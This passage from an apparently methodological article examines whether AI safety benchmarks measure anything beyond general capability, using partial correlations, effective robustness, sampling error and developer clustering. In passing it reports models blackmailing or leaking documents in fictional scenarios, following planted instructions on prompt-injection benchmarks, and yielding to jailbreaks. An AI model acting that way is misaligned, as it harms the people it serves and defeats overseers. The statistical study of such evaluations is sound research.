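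Now suppose the capability score has a reliability of 0.8. By Spearman's formula for noise, its correlations with safety and the outcome shrink by a factor of √0.8, to 0.72 and 0.54. Their product is 0.38 instead of 0.48, and the partial correlation is 0.16. The safety score appears to add something because it contains information about capability that the noisy capability score lacks.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data for 120 summer days. People buy more ice cream and swim more on hot days, so ice cream sales correlated with swimming pool deaths at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a statistically significant partial correlation of 0.33.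 In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, ice cream sales appeared to have their own link with drowning 92% of the time.

A bigger sample makes this mistake more likely. Extra data reduce random error but not the bias from a noisy control, so the false result looks more certain. In the AI example, a spurious 0.16 would usually not be statistically significant in a panel of 26 models. It would have an even chance of being significant with about 145 models, and would almost certainly be significant with the 4,395 models in Kearns's panel.

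Westfall and Yarkoni also show that two noisy tests of the same construct can each predict an outcome after controlling for the other, because each makes up for some of the other's errors. This result is a common argument for treating two tests as measures of different constructs. If both tests have a reliability of 0.8 and the construct correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, a study of 300 people will wrongly find two constructs more than 65% of the time. A "safety" benchmark that was only another capability test could look distinct from capability for the same reason.

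Their main remedy is structural equation modelling, which uses several tests of each construct to estimate the constructs and the noise together. They tried it on data from 604 people who had taken two personality questionnaires, each with its own scales for extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. The two versions of a trait often seemed to contribute separately to predicting people's behaviour in ordinary regressions, but almost never did in the structural models.

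With only one test per construct, researchers can't estimate the noise this way. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis with a range of assumed reliabilities to see where the conclusion changes. One of the questionnaires had an extra scale for honesty and humility. It predicted illegal drug use beyond the five standard traits only if the assumed reliabilities were at least 0.78, but the average estimate from the data was 0.74.

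With three variables, you can find the tipping point by hand. Correcting for noise in the capability score changes the top of the formula to reliability × r_SY − r_SC × r_CY, which is zero when

reliability = (r_SC × r_CY) / r_SY

For the first row of the table, this ratio is 0.48/0.5, or 0.96, so even a very good capability score might leave a remainder that small by accident. The ratio is 0.24 for the second row and 0.69 for the third, so those two results would hold even if the capability score were fairly noisy.

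Structural models need a lot of data. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a control variable strongly related to both the new score and the outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3, a study needed about 80 cases if the control was perfectly reliable, 180 if its reliability was 0.8, and 1,200 if it was 0.4. For a partial correlation of 0.2, it needed about 200, 400 and 2,300 cases. Few AI panels have even the 180 models needed to detect the larger correlation when the control's reliability is 0.8.

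An easier option for AI researchers is to improve the control by running more capability benchmarks. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of their average as kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). The mean correlation among Ren and colleagues' 12 capability benchmarks was 0.675, so one benchmark has a reliability of about 0.68 as a measure of what they share, and the average of all 12 has a reliability of 0.96. In the example where safety adds nothing, the spurious partial correlation would be 0.24 with one benchmark as the control and 0.04 with the average of all 12.

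Adding benchmarks to the capability score helps only if they cover abilities the safety test depends on. For example, an honesty test with very long prompts might depend on skill at reading long documents. If no benchmark in the capability score tests that skill, its effect stays in the remainder and looks like honesty.

### Effective robustness

Researchers in image recognition have used residuals to score individual models. They wanted to know whether a classifier still works on pictures that differ from its training data, such as new photographs or sketches. Classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better on these pictures too, so a high score on them might only reflect that accuracy.

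*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points while the first loses only 5. Comparing the drops isn't quite fair either, because standard models don't all lose the same number of points.

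Their solution, effective robustness, starts with the usual relationship between the two accuracies among standard models. It is close to a straight line after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

expected shifted accuracy = σ(w × ln(x / (1 − x)) + b)

Here x is ordinary accuracy, σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the capability index, and w and b are the slope and intercept. A model's effective robustness is its actual shifted accuracy minus this expected value. If w is 1 and b is −0.5, for example, the expected values for the two models are 70.8% and 84.5%, so their effective robustness is +4.2 and −8.5 percentage points.

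Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 86 whose developers had tried to make them more robust. They used ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the original test. For standard models, accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy on the new photographs almost perfectly. Most of the robustness techniques did not make models do better than this prediction. Training on much larger and more varied collections sometimes did, but the best gains were one or two points, and one model trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than predicted.

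A technique can also raise effective robustness by making a model worse at the ordinary test. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in a model's shifted accuracy when the technique is applied. On a test of similar video frames, models trained to resist tiny pixel changes averaged 6.7 points above the line. But among models of one standard design, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. A developer could likewise improve a safety score based only on residuals by making a model less capable, without making it safer.

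*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 trained models. For satellite images from later years, the line explained 98.4% of the variation in transformed accuracy. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, only moved it along the line. The exception most relevant to safety was tumour detection in tissue samples. Among models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Effective robustness has little meaning in this case because there is no line to measure it from.

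#### The choice of ordinary test

Effective robustness became well known through CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP was far above the line for standard classifiers. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out training set size as the reason, because changing the amount of data without changing the kind did not affect effective robustness.

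Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found that much of the effect came from the choice of ordinary test. Earlier researchers had used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. That test suits models trained on ImageNet but understates the ordinary skill of models trained on other pictures. When Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, another collection, the CLIP-style models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test but less robust when YFCC was.

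They then predicted shifted accuracy from two ordinary tests together, one for each source of training data. When they used ImageNet alone, models trained on LAION, a large set of captioned web images, scored an average of 6.0 points higher than predicted. When they used both tests, the average difference was 0.0. On a shifted test of images such as drawings and sculptures, adding the second test raised the share of variation explained from 22% to 98%. As in the ice cream result, most of the apparent extra robustness came from a poor control.

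One could object that the second test removed too much, because if the LAION test contained drawings, controlling for it would remove part of the skill that the shifted test was supposed to measure. Shi and colleagues assume that the two ordinary tests are much more like each other than like the shifted ones. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) gives some reason to doubt this for LAION, since the collection contained both natural photographs and artistic renditions, which could be separated. On sketches, a CLIP model trained only on the photographs performed much closer to an ImageNet classifier than one trained on the renditions did. Whether or not the second test removed too much, CLIP seems to owe its advantage to having seen similar pictures before, not to a general ability to cope with unfamiliar ones.

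Some models that average a network's weights from before and after extra training were still 4.7 points above expectation, but Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because it is unclear what counts as such a model's training data. Their method also requires knowing what every model was trained on. Companies rarely disclose this for leading language models, so nobody could apply the method to them directly.

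#### Problems with the line itself

Other researchers have questioned what a tight line means. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on the shifted test. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that a strong positive line can result from averaging over very different examples. MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average performance there was high. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular shifted tests leave out the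 harmful shifts they are supposed to measure.

Safety scores are also averages, so a benchmark could correlate closely with capability overall and still contain a group of questions on which the most capable models do worst. A residual calculated from the overall score would not reveal this.

Residuals are also noisier than the scores they come from. Suppose a safety score has a reliability of 0.8 and correlates at 0.8 with a capability score that has no noise. Capability accounts for 64% of the safety score's variance and noise for 20%, which leaves only 16% for real variation in something else. More than half of the variation in the residuals (20 parts out of 36) is noise. A ranking of models by these residuals would be much less reliable than the original safety ranking.

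### AGC-Bench and the case for a creativity factor

Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) used these methods to argue that their creativity benchmark, *AGC-Bench*, measures something distinct from general capability. They combined 67 sets of text tasks from earlier research and ran 83 models on them. They grouped the tasks into six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, storytelling, figurative language and humour. In a factor analysis of the six domain scores, a single factor, which they named C, accounted for 81.5% of the variance.

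A factor that large could simply be general capability. To check, Beaty and colleagues gave the models 500 letter puzzles as a test of fluid reasoning, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows one string of letters changing into another, and the solver has to make the same change to a new string. The puzzles used shuffled alphabets so that models couldn't rely on memorized patterns. The researchers then regressed puzzle scores out of each domain score and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. The first factor still accounted for 76.8% of the variance, so they concluded that C is not the same thing as fluid reasoning.

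This check is much weaker than it sounds, because it would give the same result whether C was creativity, general capability or fluency in English. The puzzles correlate at only 0.53 with the overall creativity score, so they account for just 28% of its variance. Removing that share would lower the average correlation between domains from 0.78 to about 0.71. The earlier formula for equally correlated tests then gives a first factor of (1 + 5 × 0.71)/6, or 76% of the variance, almost exactly what Beaty and colleagues found. The calculation depends on how strongly the puzzles correlate with the factor and requires no assumption about what the factor is.

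Beaty and colleagues had better controls for general capability than the puzzles they used. The overall creativity score had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many capability benchmarks, and 0.76 with GPQA, a graduate-level science test. They report these correlations but did not control for either measure when analyzing the factor. They preferred the puzzles because the index mixes reasoning with knowledge and covers only some of their models. That choice makes sense if the rival explanation is fluid reasoning, but if it is general capability, they needed to control for both reasoning and knowledge.

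Even so, removing the index would probably have left a first factor of 64% to 71%, by the same kind of calculation. Six tests that correlate this strongly will still share a large common factor after a control is removed, unless the control is nearly identical to that factor. A remaining factor is therefore weak evidence that the tests measure something distinct from the control.

The correlation of 0.77 between the creativity score and the capability index is more informative. Scores in the six domains correlate so strongly that their average has a reliability of about 0.95. If the creativity score and the index measured exactly the same thing, a correlation as low as 0.77 would mean the index had a reliability of only about 0.62, which is implausibly low for a combination of many benchmarks. The creativity score therefore probably measures something that the index doesn't, which might be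 creativity or a writing style that the AI graders score highly. The researchers found a single factor among tasks scored by formula and another among tasks scored by AI graders, but that doesn't establish that the two factors are the same.

Beaty and colleagues also tried changing the models' behaviour. Telling 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" raised their creativity scores by 1.40 standard deviations of the change between conditions. Turning on reasoning in 10 models raised them by 0.34. This is reasonable evidence that the scores respond to attempts at creativity. But the experiments used a separate set of five tasks, scored for novelty and diversity, so the findings may not hold for the full benchmark. Model rankings on the two sets correlated at only 0.56, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 14th of 80 on the full benchmark but last on the five tasks.

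The most relevant test used an outside criterion: each model rated 1,862 pieces of creative work that people had already rated. Models with higher creativity scores agreed more with the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.66 across 74 models. After controlling for tests of reasoning and knowledge, the partial correlation was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.53. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining correlation, but error in the controls plausibly could. In the invented example, controlling for a single capability benchmark left a partial correlation of 0.24 when the true value was zero.

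The criterion also concerns judging creative work, and a model could be a good critic without having original ideas. A stronger test would have people rate the models' own stories and ideas without knowing which model wrote them. Researchers could then check whether the creativity score predicts those ratings better than a capability score built from a dozen benchmarks does alone.

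## How the choice of models changes the result

Every correlation in the earlier sections comes from a particular panel of models, and another panel would have given a different figure. Some of the difference is chance, and the rest depends on who built the models, how close they are in capability, and which models the researchers left out.

### Sampling error

Suppose a safety score has nothing to do with capability. In a small panel, the more capable models will still happen to score a little better or worse than the others, so the correlation will rarely be exactly zero. To work out how far it is likely to stray, statisticians convert the correlation r to

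z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Across repeated samples of n independent models, z has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation is. With 18 models, the standard deviation is 0.26, so 95% of samples give a z within 0.51 of the true value. If the true correlation is zero, those z values convert back to correlations between −0.47 and +0.47.

| Models in the panel | 95% range if the true correlation is zero | 95% interval around an observed 0.40 |
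|---|---|---|
| 7 | ±0.75 | −0.51 to 0.89 |
| 12 | ±0.57 | −0.23 to 0.79 |
| 18 | ±0.47 | −0.08 to 0.73 |
| 26 | ±0.39 | 0.01 to 0.68 |
| 41 | ±0.31 | 0.11 to 0.63 |
| 100 | ±0.20 | 0.22 to 0.55 |

The row for 26 models applies to Ren and colleagues' chat panel. Narrowing the interval around a correlation of 0.40 to 0.1 on either side would take about 270 models. All these intervals are slightly wider for rank correlations.

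Adding questions to the test doesn't solve this problem. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about cell biology, has 6,077 questions but compares multiple-choice and open-ended scores across only 11 models. The rank correlation was 0.96, with an interval of 0.77 to 1.00 when the researchers resampled the models. They also resampled the scientific papers behind the questions, but note that this doesn't add models.

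### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* used four safety benchmarks to test whether someone choosing a model for an agent could use one benchmark in place of another. Several correlations changed as the panel of models grew.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What a high score means | Models with usable scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Label 571 records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe | It recognizes safe records as safe | 21 |
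| InjecAgent | Use tools whose output contains planted instructions | It ignores the planted instructions | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Respond to 44 harmful tasks with several steps | It completes little of the harmful work | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Work in a simulated office chat that contains planted instructions | It ignores the planted instructions | 5 |

Most of the comparisons use the R-Judge score in the table rather than the official one, because a model can do well on the official score by always answering "unsafe". Five models were too few to say anything about AgentDojo. Eighteen models had scores on all of the other three benchmarks.

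The full panel had 22 models from 2024 and 2025, made by nine developers. Six of the models were OpenAI's. The capability score was the average of standardized scores on MMLU and GPQA. The researchers ran both tests on every model with the same procedure instead of using developers' published figures. Neither test involves tools or planning, so adjusting for this score could leave some agentic skill in the remainder.

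#### The trade-off that disappeared

The rank correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64 across the first seven models but +0.02 across 18 models. The result from seven models alone could easily have been attributed to caution, with models that refuse harmful tasks also labeling harmless records as dangerous.

The early correlation of −0.64, from seven models, has an interval of −0.94 to +0.22, so it was never good evidence of a trade-off. The researchers also drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, and a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Two unrelated scores would produce correlations this large about as often. Even the figure of +0.02 is imprecise, since leaving out one developer at a time gave values from −0.22 to +0.39.

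R-Judge's correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20. This drop is harder to attribute to chance, because 0.16 is below the confidence interval for the nine-model correlation, which runs from 0.43 to 0.97. However, that interval assumes that the models are independent random draws and that nobody picked the correlation for its size. The first nine models may have been unusual, or this correlation may have stood out because it was the largest of many.

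The benchmarks still rank the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm, but recognized only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. Noise in the questions can't explain much of this disagreement. The researchers estimated each full benchmark's reliability by splitting its questions into halves, and the result was at least 0.96 for all three. They ran each model only once, so this estimate leaves out variation between runs. They find the disagreement unsurprising, because judging records and resisting planted instructions are different behaviours, but a buyer who swapped one score for another would still get a different ranking.

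#### Links with outside outcomes

The researchers compared the safety scores with three outcomes from other tests. The first was success at 40 customer-service tasks, which correlated with the capability score at 0.60. After adjusting for capability, its correlations with the safety scores were −0.09 for R-Judge, +0.16 for InjecAgent and −0.23 for AgentHarm, none of them significant. But the audit could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The interval for AgentHarm runs from −0.79 to +0.23, and a panel of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.62 or larger.

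The second outcome was safety on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, which the researchers wrapped in three published jailbreak templates. Across 19 models, AgentHarm correlated with it at +0.72 after adjustment. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the correlation is convergent evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense. It suggests that AgentHarm measures something other than exam knowledge, but it doesn't show that AgentHarm measures safety in general, and its adjusted correlation with the third outcome was only +0.13.

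That third outcome came from fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Across 21 models, capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding this behaviour, so more capable models tended to do these things more often. The researchers then added 19 models, most of them newer. The correlation was +0.07 among the added models and −0.16 across all 40.

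It isn't clear whether the relationship really weakened. The 95% interval for the change between the two panels runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero. A different mix of developers doesn't explain the new figure, because subsets of the larger panel with the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17. Newer models may behave differently, but the data don't establish that.

The original panel had only 20 models, but one contrast in it was large enough to hold up. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success at customer service and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. The interval for the gap between these correlations is 0.49 to 1.48, and leaving out any one developer barely changed it.

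### Why models are not independent

The formula for sampling error treats each model as a separate piece of evidence. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini come from the same company and probably share much of their training data and safety training, so if one resists jailbreaks, the other probably does too. *Repeated Measures Correlation* describes the same problem in psychology, where researchers measure each person several times and then analyse the measurements as if they came from different people. It says this practice is widespread and often produces wrong results.

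Related models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 open models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added another 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies, so keeping one model per developer wouldn't make a panel fully independent.

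These results concern single answers to exam questions, and models could make the same mistakes on those questions without having similar safety scores. The same caution applies to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which nine models from seven families judged the same items and together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss of information. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to test prompts that come from a shared template:

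effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of observations in a cluster, and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. For the correlation between two unrelated scores, the formula uses the product of the two scores' ρ values in place of ρ. Suppose a panel has 20 models, four from each of five developers, and ρ is 0.8 for both capability and safety. The product is 0.64, so the effective sample size is 20/(1 + 3 × 0.64), or about 7. Chance correlations could then easily reach 0.7, whereas with 20 independent models they would usually stay within about ±0.44.

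#### A correlation that vanishes within each developer

In the invented table below, each cell gives a model's capability score followed by its safety score.

| Developer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20, 32 | 25, 38 | 30, 29 | 35, 35 | 0.00 |
| Y | 45, 52 | 50, 58 | 55, 49 | 60, 55 | 0.00 |
| Z | 70, 82 | 75, 88 | 80, 79 | 85, 85 | 0.00 |
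| All 12 models | | | | | 0.90 |

Across all 12 models, the correlation is 0.90, and the formula for independent models gives an interval of 0.66 to 0.97. But within each developer, the more capable models are no safer than the less capable ones. The whole correlation comes from differences between developers, with Z ahead of Y on both scores and Y ahead of X. Z may have more money to spend on both. This is weak evidence because three developers would rank in the same order on both scores one time in six by chance.

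Averaging each developer's models removes the dependence between models from the same developer, but leaves three points with a correlation of 1.00. Subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores removes the differences between developers and leaves a correlation of zero.

A correlation can even reverse direction, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of speed and accuracy. People who work faster on mental tests also tend to be more accurate, but any one person makes more mistakes when hurrying.

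Which correlation matters depends on the question. A buyer choosing among all 12 models can use the 0.90, since the more capable ones tend to be safer. A researcher who wants to know whether safety will improve as a developer trains more capable models should use the correlations within each developer's models. Ren and colleagues' argument about safetywashing concerns this second question, but their correlations mix models from many developers. Even correlations within one developer's models don't isolate the effect of capability, because the developer may change its safety training from one model to the next.

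#### The audit's figures for each developer

The expanded panel in *Safety, or Just Capability?* had at least four models from each of six developers. The table shows how capability correlated with the two safety outcomes among each developer's models.

| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
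| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | 30 | −0.14 | +0.26 |

There are far too few models per company to conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic have a policy of making their stronger models safer while Mistral does not. With four models, three out of four random orderings give a correlation of at least 0.40, positive or negative. The averages are more useful, and they are close to the correlations across the whole panel (−0.16 and +0.34), so the correlations did not disappear here as they did in the invented table.

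After adjusting for capability, the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in models' ranks on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% on resisting jailbreaks. Capability accounted for less than 3% of the variation in ranks on avoiding blackmail and leaks (a correlation of −0.16). The models o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar capability scores, but avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively. Some of this difference may reflect agentic skill that exam questions don't measure. Still, a buyer would learn more about these outcomes from the developer's name than from the capability score.

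Resampling whole developers is one way to account for the clustering. A computer draws developers at random, some of them more than once, keeps all the models of each, and recalculates the correlation. After thousands of draws, or every possible one, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. For the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, the formula for independent models gives about 0.38 to 0.89. Resampling the eight developers gives 0.17 to 0.97, so the link probably exists but could be weak.

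### Twelve newer models

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with newer models in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. ODCV-Bench presents 40 scenarios in which an agent could meet a performance target by breaking ethical or legal rules.

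Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the benchmarks rank the models in the same order and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. Across the 11 models with complete results, they report a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) and conclude that the rankings agree no more than random ones would. For example, Grok 4.20 had the worst result on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo.

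W does not fully reflect how poorly some of the benchmarks separated the models. Ten of the 11 models let through no attacks on InjecAgent, and the eleventh let through one in 50, so this benchmark hardly ranked them. Recalculating W from the published scores, with the usual correction for ties, gives about 0.19. That is still below 0.25, so the conclusion stands, but it rests mostly on the other three benchmarks. On AgentHarm, each model faced only 50 tasks, and the intervals for most of the models overlap.

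InjecAgent separated the older models in the audit well, with scores from 17% to 99%. It may be too easy for the newer models, but Li and colleagues used a different selection of attacks, so the two sets of results aren't fully comparable.

The most worrying disagreement is between InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which both test whether models follow planted instructions and so ought to agree. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed none of the planted instructions on InjecAgent and all of them on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues consider the AgentDojo result a real weakness, because models ranked similarly across four of its simulated workplaces. But a fault in how they ran AgentDojo could produce the same consistency. The disagreement needs an explanation before anyone treats either score as a measure of resistance to planted instructions.

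### How analysis choices change agreement

Researchers can also get different answers from the same results by analysing them differently. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, using more than 50 benchmarks and over 200 models. They mainly used Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

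The choice of comparison benchmark made a large difference. AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but 0.57 with MT-Bench, although both of those benchmarks involve judging conversations. Perlitz and colleagues therefore recommend combining several benchmarks into one reference, as a capability score does.

The number of models also affected the result. The rank correlation (tau) between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on which models were included. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range. A correlation with capability based on ten models would still vary a lot by chance.

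Benchmarks also agreed much less about models of similar quality than about a random selection, and almost never agreed on the top three. This follows from the arithmetic of correlation. Suppose a safety score correlates at r with capability in a broad panel, and a narrower panel has only a fraction u of the original spread in capability. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the new correlation is

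r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.80 falls to 0.55 when the spread of capability scores is half as large, and to 0.32 when it is a quarter as large. The same safety test would therefore correlate strongly with capability across models of all sizes, but have a low correlation by Ren and colleagues' standard among the leading models. A developer could get the low correlation by leaving weak models out of the panel.

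The choice of correlation formula also affects the result. Pearson correlations were about 0.2 higher than tau for the same pairs of benchmarks, so a fixed threshold such as 0.7 is much harder to reach with tau. Perlitz and colleagues suggest comparing a new benchmark's correlation with a reference to existing benchmarks' correlations with that same reference. Their recommendations on references, models and thresholds, applied together, reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

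### What to report about a panel

Li and colleagues propose a minimum standard for reports on agent-safety benchmarks. It includes correlations with capability benchmarks and confidence intervals across repeated runs, but not a description of the models tested. A capability correlation is hard to interpret without that description, because "twenty models" could mean twenty companies' best systems or twenty adaptations of one open model. Researchers should list the exact model versions, their developers and release dates, and the range of capability scores.

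Researchers should also say how they chose the models and whether they had already seen some results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* added models in stages after looking at earlier findings, so it describes all its analyses as exploratory. It had set a threshold of 0.30 for continuing to study one promising link, between R-Judge and avoiding blackmail and leaks. The link fell from 0.41 across 18 models to 0.23 across 25, so the study stopped pursuing it. Reporting only the first figure would have made the link look stronger than it did in the later data.

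A report should explain why any models are missing, because they are rarely missing at random. In the audit, the share of InjecAgent outputs that were valid ranged from 39% to 100% across models and tended to be higher for more capable ones. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score. When the researchers tried every possible pair of scores for them, AgentHarm's correlation with the jailbreak test ranged from 0.46 to 0.78. With both scores set at 0.90, the interval from resampling developers ran from −0.22 to 0.90, which includes zero, so two missing models were enough to leave the correlation in doubt.

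Researchers should report the correlation with two intervals, one from resampling models and one from resampling developers. The second interval is rough when there are few developers, so it helps to also give the range of correlations from leaving out one developer at a time. Correlations within developers are worth reporting wherever there are enough models. Researchers should also report a separate correlation for the most capable models if they expect buyers to use the safety score to choose between them.

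## Factor tests and prediction tests compared

The checks so far compare a new benchmark with one capability score. Two stricter tests use all the separate scores in a suite. In a factor test, researchers check whether a group of new benchmarks forms its own factor, which would mean the benchmarks share something the rest of the suite lacks. In a prediction test, they hide one benchmark, predict its scores from the others, and check whether several factors predict it better than a single general index.

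In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) ran both tests on the same data and got opposite answers. The data came from "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, but the same tests can be run on safety benchmarks.

### The data and the plan

Zhu saved Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard on July 6, 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each one model at one reasoning or effort setting. Dropping benchmarks and configurations with too few scores left 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12, and both tests use only those.

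Four of the benchmarks are economic. GDPval ranks models by comparing their work on professional tasks head to head. Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of tasks to complete at the command line. In τ²-Bench, a model uses software tools while talking to a simulated customer, and in τ³-Banking it does the same for banking procedures. The other eight cover scientific knowledge, research coding, physics, long documents and following instructions.

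The plan contained four hypotheses with numerical thresholds, and the second had two parts. File timestamps show that Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the data, but timestamps are weaker evidence of this order than a public registration.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| 2a. That factor tracks release date | R² of at least 0.30, the highest of any factor | 0.505 | Yes |
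| 2b. Adjusting for date shrinks its share | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| 3. Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four load at least 0.40, and more than on any other | Only one factor kept | No |
| 4. Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks gain | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Yes, with linear methods |

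### Adjusting for release date

Release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on the first factor. Newer models do better on almost everything, so two benchmarks can correlate just because scores on both have risen over time. Zhu removed this trend in the way that Kearns had removed the effect of model size, since developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts. For each benchmark,

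score = a + b × release date + residual

and the factor analysis then uses only the residuals. For example, if two benchmarks correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.70 with release date, their residuals correlate at 0.61.

The first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the adjustment may have made no difference. With one configuration per base model, the fall was 24.1 points, which would have met the threshold. The threshold was somewhat arbitrary, because Zhu had based it on a misreading of Kearns's results and left it unchanged after discovering the mistake.

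The 74.5% figure probably understates the strength of the general factor. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, and a single factor has 100% of the common variance by definition, so Zhu calculated the share from a three-factor solution. The squared loadings on those factors add up to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, and 7.79 is 74.5% of the total. But the largest eigenvalue of the 12 benchmarks was 9.53. Subtracting the small part specific to individual benchmarks leaves about 9.4 for the strongest single dimension, or 90% of the common variance. Variants of the analysis gave shares of 90% to 95%. The fitting method doesn't always put that dimension first, and Zhu notes that the method's leading direction is weakly determined in these data. Some of the fall after date adjustment could therefore come from the method choosing a different first axis.

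Like the adjustment for size, the adjustment for release date removes some real ability, because later models have better data and training methods. The residuals are most useful to a buyer choosing between models released at about the same time.

### No separate economic factor

Parallel analysis still kept only one factor after the date adjustment, so the economic benchmarks failed the factor test. Zhu extracted three factors anyway and labelled the result exploratory. All four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01.

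That factor is hard to call economic, because two other tests loaded on it more strongly than τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking did. Terminal-Bench Hard, which is classed as scientific coding in the analysis, loaded at 0.82, and AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalizes wrong answers, loaded at 0.69. The boundary of the economic group was already uncertain, since Terminal-Bench Hard was classed as economic in the original plan.

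### Predicting a hidden benchmark

For the prediction test, Zhu used a procedure called leave-one-benchmark-out. Suppose the target is GDPval. The researcher removes its column, leaving 11 benchmarks, and divides the 96 configurations into five groups. The researcher sets one group aside, fits three factors to the other four, and uses regression to relate the factor scores to GDPval. The fitted weights are then used to compute factor scores for the remaining group, and the regression converts these into predicted GDPval scores. After five rounds, every configuration has a prediction from a model fitted without it. The researcher then repeats the process, replacing the factors with a single index, the average of the 11 standardized scores.

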